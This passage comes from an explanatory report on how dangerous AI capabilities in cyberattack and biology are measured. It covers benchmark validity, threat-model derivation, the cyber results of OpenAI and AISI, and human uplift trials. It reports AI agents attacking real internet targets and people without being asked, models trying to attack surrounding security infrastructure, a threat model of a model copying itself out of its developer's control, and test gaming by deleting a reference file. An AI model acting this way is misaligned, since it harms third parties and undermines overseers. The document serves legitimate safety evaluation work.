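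It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check this claim. It concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' version of the general index included only one dedicated cybersecurity test, Cybench.

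#### No point that means danger

Epoch AI says absolute values of its index are meaningless by themselves. An index of 150 means a model is as capable as GPT-5 across the benchmarks, but a release manager still has to find out whether GPT-5 could help a beginner grow a pathogen.

A developer could estimate a danger threshold for a particular threat by comparing index values with the results of human trials. If beginners made no progress with any model below 145 and succeeded with most models above 155, a model's index value would be some evidence of whether it posed that threat. But the developer would have to run these safety-linked tests before it could rely on the general index. It would also have to recheck the threshold regularly, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, and a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed.

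#### Saturation

A test tells models apart best when its difficulty is close to their ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor that responds strongly only within a narrow range. Under the index formula, an improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 55% on one benchmark would raise it from 95% to just 95.9% on an easier benchmark with the same slope. With a few hundred questions, the second change would be too small to distinguish from noise.

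Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If a developer keeps using an old suite, each new model will eventually score about the same as the last. This is most dangerous when the manager treats "no higher than the last safe model" as a reason for release, because a saturated test will give that result for almost any model.

Combining benchmarks of different difficulty helps, and is one of the main reasons for having an index. But the hardest benchmarks, which the index needs for the newest models, have the least reliable difficulty estimates. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on these benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

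#### Unclear constructs

A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Although 78% of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

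The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by reusing a biology exam that tests textbook facts when the threat depends on noticing that a culture has gone wrong.

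The review's experts agreed only moderately on the sample that two of them coded, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from model results. Models' rankings were often as similar between a "knowledge" and a "reasoning" benchmark as between two benchmarks with the same label. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A high score for "scientific reasoning" may therefore reflect broad knowledge, or skill with multiple-choice questions.

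### The case for using general scores anyway

Despite these faults, general ability often predicts hazardous ability. WMDP scores correlated with the capability score at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, which is higher than the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks. In 2024, someone who knew only a model's general score could have made a good guess about how much hazardous knowledge it had.

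The pattern extends to tests in which models carry out tasks. Apollo Research forecast scores on three of them: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. Its researchers first used release dates to predict the Chatbot Arena ratings of future leading models. These ratings come from users who vote for the answer they prefer from an anonymous pair. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to predict the task scores from the ratings. They chose this method partly because it had been competitive in trials on past data from 38 models and six other benchmarks.

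For January 2026, they forecast a Cybench score of 55% for models with basic tools and 66% for models with better prompts and tools. In effect, they predicted hacking ability from how much people liked a chatbot's answers. Such a forecast gives a developer time to prepare safeguards before the model exists.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long people take to complete the software tasks that a model can do. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test. A combined measure can do better than a single benchmark because the errors in the individual benchmarks partly cancel out.

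A hazard-linked test with only forty questions may be so noisy that a general index predicts the hazard better. General scores are also easy to obtain, and they can give some warning about dangers that nobody has listed. If a new model scores far above every earlier one, its developer has reason to look harder for new threats, even if none of the existing hazard tests shows a problem.

Correlations that are strong across a wide range of models can still be weak among the most capable ones. Ren and colleagues tested models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, but a release decision usually concerns a new model and its close competitors. Age predicts reading ability very well across a primary school but much less well within a single class, and general ability is likely to be a weaker predictor among leading models in the same way.

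Apollo Research's figures also show how much predicted scores can vary when general ability stays the same. Its January 2026 forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54% with basic tools and 87% with the best available ones. Both forecasts used the same general rating, so the 33-point difference came entirely from elicitation.

Developers can also break the link on purpose. They may train a model heavily on security work, or try to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology while leaving the rest intact. Either change would barely affect a general index. For these reasons, a general score is best used to set the starting probability of danger, such as the 10% that Heron's manager began with. A linked test is worth adding if it can change that probability further.

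### Testing whether the linked test adds anything

An evaluator can check this with a set of reference models that have already taken both general benchmarks and safety-linked evaluations. The evaluator also needs a third measurement for each model that is closer to the actual harm, such as the success rate of beginners in a laboratory trial or expert grades on a realistic simulation. It is acceptable for this measurement to be too slow or expensive for routine use, because the evaluator needs it only once per model.

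1. Calculate the general score without the linked test. If Cybench is part of the index, a comparison between Cybench and the index is partly circular.
2. Include several models close in ability to the one awaiting a decision, because a wide spread of weak and strong models will make every correlation look high.
3. Work out how closely the linked test follows the harm measurement among models with the same general score.

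The last step uses a partial correlation. Let *r*(HL) be the correlation between the harm measurement and the linked test, *r*(HG) the correlation between the harm measurement and the general score, and *r*(LG) the correlation between the linked test and the general score. Then:

partial correlation = (*r*(HL) − *r*(HG) × *r*(LG)) / √((1 − *r*(HG)²) × (1 − *r*(LG)²))

Suppose the general score has a correlation of 0.80 with the harm, *r*(HG), and 0.85 with the linked test, *r*(LG). If the linked test's correlation with the harm, *r*(HL), is 0.90, the partial correlation between them, controlling for the general score, is 0.70. The general score alone explains 64% of the variation in harm, and adding the linked test raises this to 81%. If *r*(HL) is instead 0.70, the partial correlation is only 0.06 and the linked test adds almost nothing. Nearly all of that 0.70 correlation would come from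 general ability, although it would look respectable in a report.

The answer will probably be rough. With 20 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.87, while one of 0.06 has an interval from about −0.40 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore good evidence that the linked test helps, but one of 0.06 doesn't prove that the test is useless. Models from the same family resemble one another, which widens the intervals. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models instead of individual models.

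If no harm measurement exists, the evaluator can still find out whether the linked test measures something distinct. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the models' answers on pairs of benchmarks and predicted them twice, once from a single ability shared by both benchmarks and once from a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. Using separate abilities improved the score by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks and by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal.

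A test can be distinct without being relevant, and a poetry quiz might also pass this check. The scoring format can also make a test look distinct. Giving the models a harmless test in the same format, such as finding faults in an ordinary laboratory procedure, can help detect this. If the harmless test separates the models in the same way, the dangerous content isn't what makes the safety-linked test distinct.

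The same check applies to the pass rates that Heron's manager used. Suppose that 90 of 100 dangerous reference models are strong in general, and 10 of 100 harmless ones are. Suppose also that strong models pass the linked test 20% of the time and weak models 90%, whether or not they are dangerous. Then 27 of the dangerous models and 83 of the harmless ones pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.33, below the 0.45 that the manager needs. But Heron is a strong model, and among strong models the ratio is exactly 1, so a pass would add no information to what she already knew from its general score.

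She should therefore ask for the linked test's pass rates among models of about Heron's general ability. If dangerous models in that group pass much less often than harmless ones, the test is worth running. If they pass equally often, she can skip it and decide from the general score, or ask for a test that is closer to what a beginner would have to do in the laboratory.

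## Deriving the capability to measure from a threat model

To build a safety-linked test, designers describe a threat, narrow it to a concrete scenario, list the steps an attacker would have to complete, and find the step that currently stops the attacker. They then write a task that a model can attempt and that requires the ability needed for that step. They discard possibilities at every stage, so the test is unreliable if their reasons for discarding them are weak.

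Cyberattack is a good case to follow from start to finish because the tests run entirely on computers and their results for the newest models are public.

### An insider at an infrastructure operator

Gekker and colleagues derive the capability to measure for their decision-maker, who worries that AI could enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. This threat model covers many possible events. A risk scenario is one of those events, with details such as the target and the period specified. For a different threat model, in which AI helps experts build weapons that only states could build before, their scenario is an expert attacking a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment.

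In the running example, the decision-maker cares only about insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure operator. This choice shapes the rest of the derivation, because it determines what the attacker already has:

| What an attack could require | Does the insider need help with it? | Measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ordinary software | No, this is the insider's job | No |
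| Basic knowledge of the operator's systems | No, the insider works with them | No |
| Researching the target from outside | No, the insider starts inside the network | No |
| Moving from one machine to more important ones while still able to run harmful code | Yes | Yes |

The designers leave general programming skill off the list, even though the attack requires it. The insider can already program, so the model's programming score shouldn't change the decision. This reasoning holds only for a model that helps a person. A model acting alone would need every skill in the table, so the designers would have to put programming back on the list.

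Testers still have to turn the last row into a task. They could build a copy of an operator's network, protect it with the security products that operators use, and run the model's code from a machine inside it. They would then record how often the code reaches other machines and does damage before the products stop it. The threshold would specify what rate is too high.

### Bottlenecks, hard parts and scale

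Most threats require several abilities, and an attacker can often get the same result in more than one way. Testing everything would be slow, so Gekker and colleagues recommend focusing on abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. These are usually the abilities needed to get past bottlenecks, do the hardest parts of the work, or scale up the attack.

Moving through the network is a bottleneck for the insider, who can't proceed without it. The hardest part of an attack may only slow attackers down. A skilled team may complete it every time but need months to do so, and a model that cuts this to a day changes what the team can attempt.

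Scale is the easiest of the three to miss, because each attack may look no more dangerous than before. Suppose a criminal group makes 100 attempts a year and succeeds in 5 of them. A model that leaves the success rate at 5% but lets the group make 2,000 attempts would raise successes to 100 a year. A trial that measured only the success rate would show no uplift.

Designers also have to decide how broadly to define an ability. Finding software flaws could count as one skill, or as a separate skill for each type of flaw. Gekker and colleagues advise choosing whichever definition testers can measure efficiently and the decision-maker can use.

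### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for cyberattacks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* describes the lower one, High, as one that could enable working zero-day exploits or "assist stealthy enterprise intrusions". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says a model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it has either of two capabilities. The first is developing working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human intervention, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added strong protections.

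Zero-day exploits appear at both levels, so the levels differ mostly in the words "many", "hardened" and "without human intervention". Breaking into hardened systems is the hardest part of an attacker's work. Removing the human allows attacks on a larger scale, because skilled people are scarce and a model that doesn't need them can attack as many targets as its user can pay for.

Behind the Critical level are three catastrophic scenarios:

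- someone develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system
- someone disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- someone breaks into international financial systems, with multibillion-dollar consequences

For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, develop reliable exploits, link the steps and sustain the intrusion. Most of its own published tests concern finding flaws and developing exploits.

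### How OpenAI came to judge Astra Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI initially found only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment. By September 1, the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript into a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. This was the most impressive score but also the least informative, because OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

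OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's review *GPT-6 Astra*, which also lists the ExploitGym and SRE-Bench scores below. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed at the High level.

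| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, new flaws | Turn recently disclosed browser flaws into exploits | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in a range of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 components similar to ones in OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |
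| FrontierCyber | Meet 226 attack objectives on real software and hardware | 38% | 15% |

These tests show a large improvement, but none corresponds directly to the definition of Critical. An expert-led exercise came closer. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system, some standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents working under it). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas.

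Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

The outside evidence is more mixed. FrontierCyber comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. But Astra solved none of the challenges in the top "Elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

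The two sets of results may be compatible. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's staff gave it web access and a large team of subagents. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. Even so, a browser and an operating system are only two systems, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many count as "many", so an outsider can't check whether Astra met the first condition as written.

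OpenAI didn't need to settle this before acting, since a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. In August, it had already acted on the weaker finding that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. It later required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them.

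After the first limited group of testers, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that it considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more requests. The restrictions can hinder defenders, who often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before they can decide how urgently to repair it. On a test of requests for help with this, Astra completed 92% with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it.

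### Puzzles and practice networks

For years, the standard cyber test was the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. OpenAI used these puzzles to assess the High level. Its models' scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, Particle.news reports. OpenAI has since retired the puzzles because they are saturated.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of 95 narrow tasks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each task tests a skill in isolation, and a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

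| Range | What it simulates | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, and a newer version of it 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview none, and the newer version 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

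A high puzzle score doesn't guarantee success on a range. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.4 a pass rate of 52.4% on expert-level puzzles, but at that point only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones. Much of the gap arises because errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 32 independent steps in 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete them in 72%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often try again, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all.

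Puzzles are still useful for finding out which skills a model has, and they suit a threat model in which a person needs help with only one difficult step. They become less useful as models approach the maximum score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to a small computing budget.

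Ranges are better evidence about a model that acts alone. They also resemble the insider scenario in that the model starts with network access. But The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas an insider has to get past the operator's security products. Completing this range shows that a model can attack a weakly defended network. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

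Results from the Zero Energy range partly address this. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute gave the range stronger security controls and did not plant a route for the models to find. Both Astra models found their own routes and solved the range in every run they completed. This is good evidence that they meet the second condition in OpenAI's definition, carrying out a complete attack from a high-level goal, although it came three months after OpenAI made its decision.

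Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the result's limits. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. The cost may matter as much as the success rate. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so an attacker who could get the same performance could afford many attempts.

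### Anthropic's decision to leave cyber out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's latest risk assessment, points out that cyberattack isn't among the policy's four threat models and gets no risk rating of its own. The policy therefore has no cyberattack threat model from which to derive a capability to measure.

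In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) says that, as he understands it, the argument for excluding cyberattacks is that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. People can reasonably disagree with that judgment about severity, and OpenAI evidently does, since its three scenarios include disrupted infrastructure and losses in the billions. thezvi calls the exclusion odd and thinks Anthropic has to deal with cyber risk in practice, whatever the theory.

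ai.rud.is makes a similar criticism from the contents of the risk report, where cyber was the biggest source of change despite having no chapter. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten of those runs, the models acted against real targets on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" primarily because of them.

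The severity argument is also incomplete, because cyber ability can be a bottleneck for a threat on Anthropic's list even if a cyberattack by itself falls short of catastrophe. Anthropic's misalignment threat model includes a scenario in which a model copies itself out of the company's control and then operates independently. Anyone who listed the steps for that scenario would probably decide to measure hacking ability.

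Anthropic does measure it, and has acted on the results. When pre-release tests showed a big advance in Mythos 5's offensive ability, the company delayed the model's general release until stronger safeguards were ready. A formal threshold might have led to the same decision, but without one, outsiders could not have known beforehand which result would delay a release, and nobody can hold the company to the same standard next time.

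thezvi doubts that formal thresholds make as much difference as they appear to. He expects a leading developer to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even if it falls just short of a threshold, and to rewrite the threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He would still like companies to honor their thresholds when doing so seems unnecessary, because they will be tempted to find excuses as a release approaches.

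### Where the derivation goes wrong

#### A forgotten route to harm

AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents used this access against real systems in a small number of runs, and that they took sustained action against real people. A threat model built around malicious users would not have covered this, because no user asked for the harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests.

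OpenAI's threat modeling for Astra now includes the possibility that a model causes cyber harm without a malicious user. This threat requires a different kind of test, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI modified the hardest ExploitGym tasks to tempt models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did.

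Adding a route after an incident doesn't show that the list is now complete. thezvi makes this point about the eight pathways to harm in Anthropic's misalignment assessment. Anthropic designed its defenses with those eight in mind, so their success against the eight is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. Success against pathways the designers hadn't considered would be stronger evidence, so it makes sense to ask people who didn't help write the list to look for what it omits.

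Removing an ability from the list can create the same problem. In the insider example, the designers don't test whether a model can research a target from outside. If the next attacker is an outsider, the designers will have no evidence about an ability that this attacker needs.

#### A bottleneck that moves

Irregular also tested individual skills. Average success rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, it barely changed, from 51% to 52%. An evaluator could reasonably have named exploitation as the bottleneck for Sol, but evasion is the likelier limit for Astra, and another test of exploitation would reveal little.

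Defenses also change which capability limits an attacker. If companies repair known flaws faster, finding new ones matters more, and if they monitor their networks more closely, evading detection matters more. AISI warned in April that cyber ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

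Evaluators need to do the same with their threat models. Recording which defenses they assumed helps later readers tell when those assumptions no longer hold. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing the insider's code against security products that operators use now or will install within the next year. This makes the result relevant to the decision, but the test will become outdated as operators adopt newer products.

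#### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

Gekker and colleagues show how hard it is to isolate even one ability. Testers who want to know whether a model can discover new flaws might give it a program that contains one. But the model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if it has internet access, look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

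Models can also pass a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. A capture-the-flag competition that several developers have used to measure cyber skill includes a puzzle that is mainly about finding a path through a maze. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test in which a model had to produce the same text as a reference file. The model deleted the file, submitted nothing and got a nearly perfect score.

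Scoring rules can produce failures that are just as misleading. ExploitGym counts a success only if the model uses the flaw that the testers intended, and gives no credit for partial progress. This makes sense if the test is meant to measure the ability to exploit a given flaw. But a model that broke into the system through a different flaw would score zero, even though the break-in would be just as bad for the system's owner. ExploitBench gave Astra full credit for a similar exploit using a flaw it had memorized, which overstated the model's ability because an up-to-date system would no longer have that flaw.

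Reading the record of what a model did often reveals such problems. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an exercise in attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network before it reached the industrial controls. AISI pointed out that the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking such controls. Testing that ability would have required an exercise that started at the controls.

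## Choosing between question sets, simulated tasks and human trials

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a practice network. Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons, because a person has to do the laboratory work and no evaluator would let a beginner try to make a real weapon. Every test of biological risk therefore uses a safer stand-in, such as an exam, a written plan or a less dangerous laboratory exercise, and stand-ins closer to the real work cost more.

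| Form of test | What it measures | Time to test one more model | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | What the model knows | Hours to days | Most models pass the experts |
| Simulated task | Whether the model can finish a piece of work on a computer | Hours to days | Most models complete it |
| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with the model | Days to weeks | A stronger model comes out |
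| Laboratory trial | Whether people do better practical work with the model | Months | A stronger model comes out |

### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might aid biological, chemical and cyber attacks, then wrote four-option questions about what an attacker would need to know. One version of the paper describes 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, and the published version describes 3,668.

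The exam covers material related to the most dangerous knowledge, including what an attacker would need to know earlier on and individual components of a weapon. It leaves out the most dangerous knowledge itself because publishing those questions would have helped attackers. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to create a weapon.

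WMDP is therefore most useful for clearing weak models. Leaked answers do limited damage to this use, because a model that saw the questions in training will score too high, which leads to an unnecessary further test but not to a missed danger. Training a model to score low is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues also offer WMDP as a target for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Once a developer has used WMDP for this, a low score is no longer independent evidence that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues attacked their own unlearned models and could not recover the knowledge. A developer would need a similar check in addition to the score.

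The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory practice. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no incorrect ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024.

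Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows the VCT results alongside those of three related tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. SecureBio's expert reference scores are higher than those of the typical scientist it tested.

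| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems, answered in free text | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

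All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the best five were within one percentage point of one another. If Heron's manager failed any model that scored at or above expert level, almost any current model would fail, whether or not it was dangerous. A fail would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so she would learn almost nothing from it. A score well below the experts' would still be informative if the model had really tried, since these tests count a refusal as a wrong answer.

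How models compare with experts also depends on question format. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two troubleshooting tests. On 350 virology questions, every model beat the average human score of 40%. For the other test, OpenAI removed the options from 108 multiple-choice questions about errors in published protocols, so models had to write their own answers. Every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience.

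The open-ended version is closer to real use, because someone whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of possible answers to choose from. But free-text questions go out of date too. By late 2026, Beam had scored more than twice the expert reference on World-Class Biology.

### Simulated tasks

A simulated task requires a finished piece of work. In one that Reflection AI ran, models had to use ordinary programming tools to produce a DNA design for each of ten targets, and a program checked the result. Three of the 13 models succeeded in every completed attempt. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 and ranked eleventh.

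Beam did as well as the leaders on a more lenient measure, solving every target at least once in three attempts, as did ten other models. This measure is more relevant to misuse if the user can tell a good design from a bad one, because such a user can try again. A beginner who can't tell the difference depends on the success rate of a single attempt.

Reflection AI warns that passing the program's checks doesn't show that a design would work in a laboratory. Cyber ranges have a similar weakness because they may lack defenders, but a successful attack on one is at least a real attack on real software. A DNA design on a computer is only preparation for laboratory work that someone still has to do.

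### Planning trials

In a planning trial, participants write plans but do no laboratory work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric of the key steps. These details come from *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The comparison lists no such trial for the other six companies, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

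The trial was one of many biological tests in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, alongside knowledge questions, written virology tasks and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. Anthropic's threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. After the tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave such help, so it released the model with its third level of safeguards.

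Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action", in a statement that Ho and Berg (2025) quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. One reason it gave was that its models' knowledge of such weapons kept improving. With so few people in each group, one unusually good or bad plan can shift the average substantially, so a trial of this size will often be inconclusive. The standard Anthropic used handles this safely, because an unclear result leads to more safeguards.

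Anthropic ran two more trials with people for Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. In the virology trial, graders counted the critical failures in each protocol. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, gives these averages:

- 11.6 with the internet only
- 6.5 with Opus 4.6
- 4.3 with Mythos Preview

People with Mythos Preview had 63% fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, most of the Mythos Preview group's protocols would still have failed. Counting critical failures shows models becoming more helpful before anybody succeeds, whereas a pass-or-fail score might have shown no difference between the groups.

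The scores in Reflection AI's planning trial were too low to be very informative. Its 20 participants had no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted indicators. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

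Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, though it acknowledged that the trial was small. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because no group worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure uplift over existing tools, and five hours may have been too short for almost anyone to score. The participant who scored 56 points also deserves more attention than the median of zero. A lone attacker is likely to be one of the few people who get furthest, and an average or a median is a poor measure of what those few can do. One high score among ten people could be a fluke, and testing more people would help show whether it was.

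### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants had internet access, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

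Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without them.

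People with access to models did better on some smaller parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without access, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5% and considered an effect above 2.6 unlikely. This is the most useful estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. It is also an average over tasks and people, so it doesn't show how much the models might help an unusually able or determined beginner.

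### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

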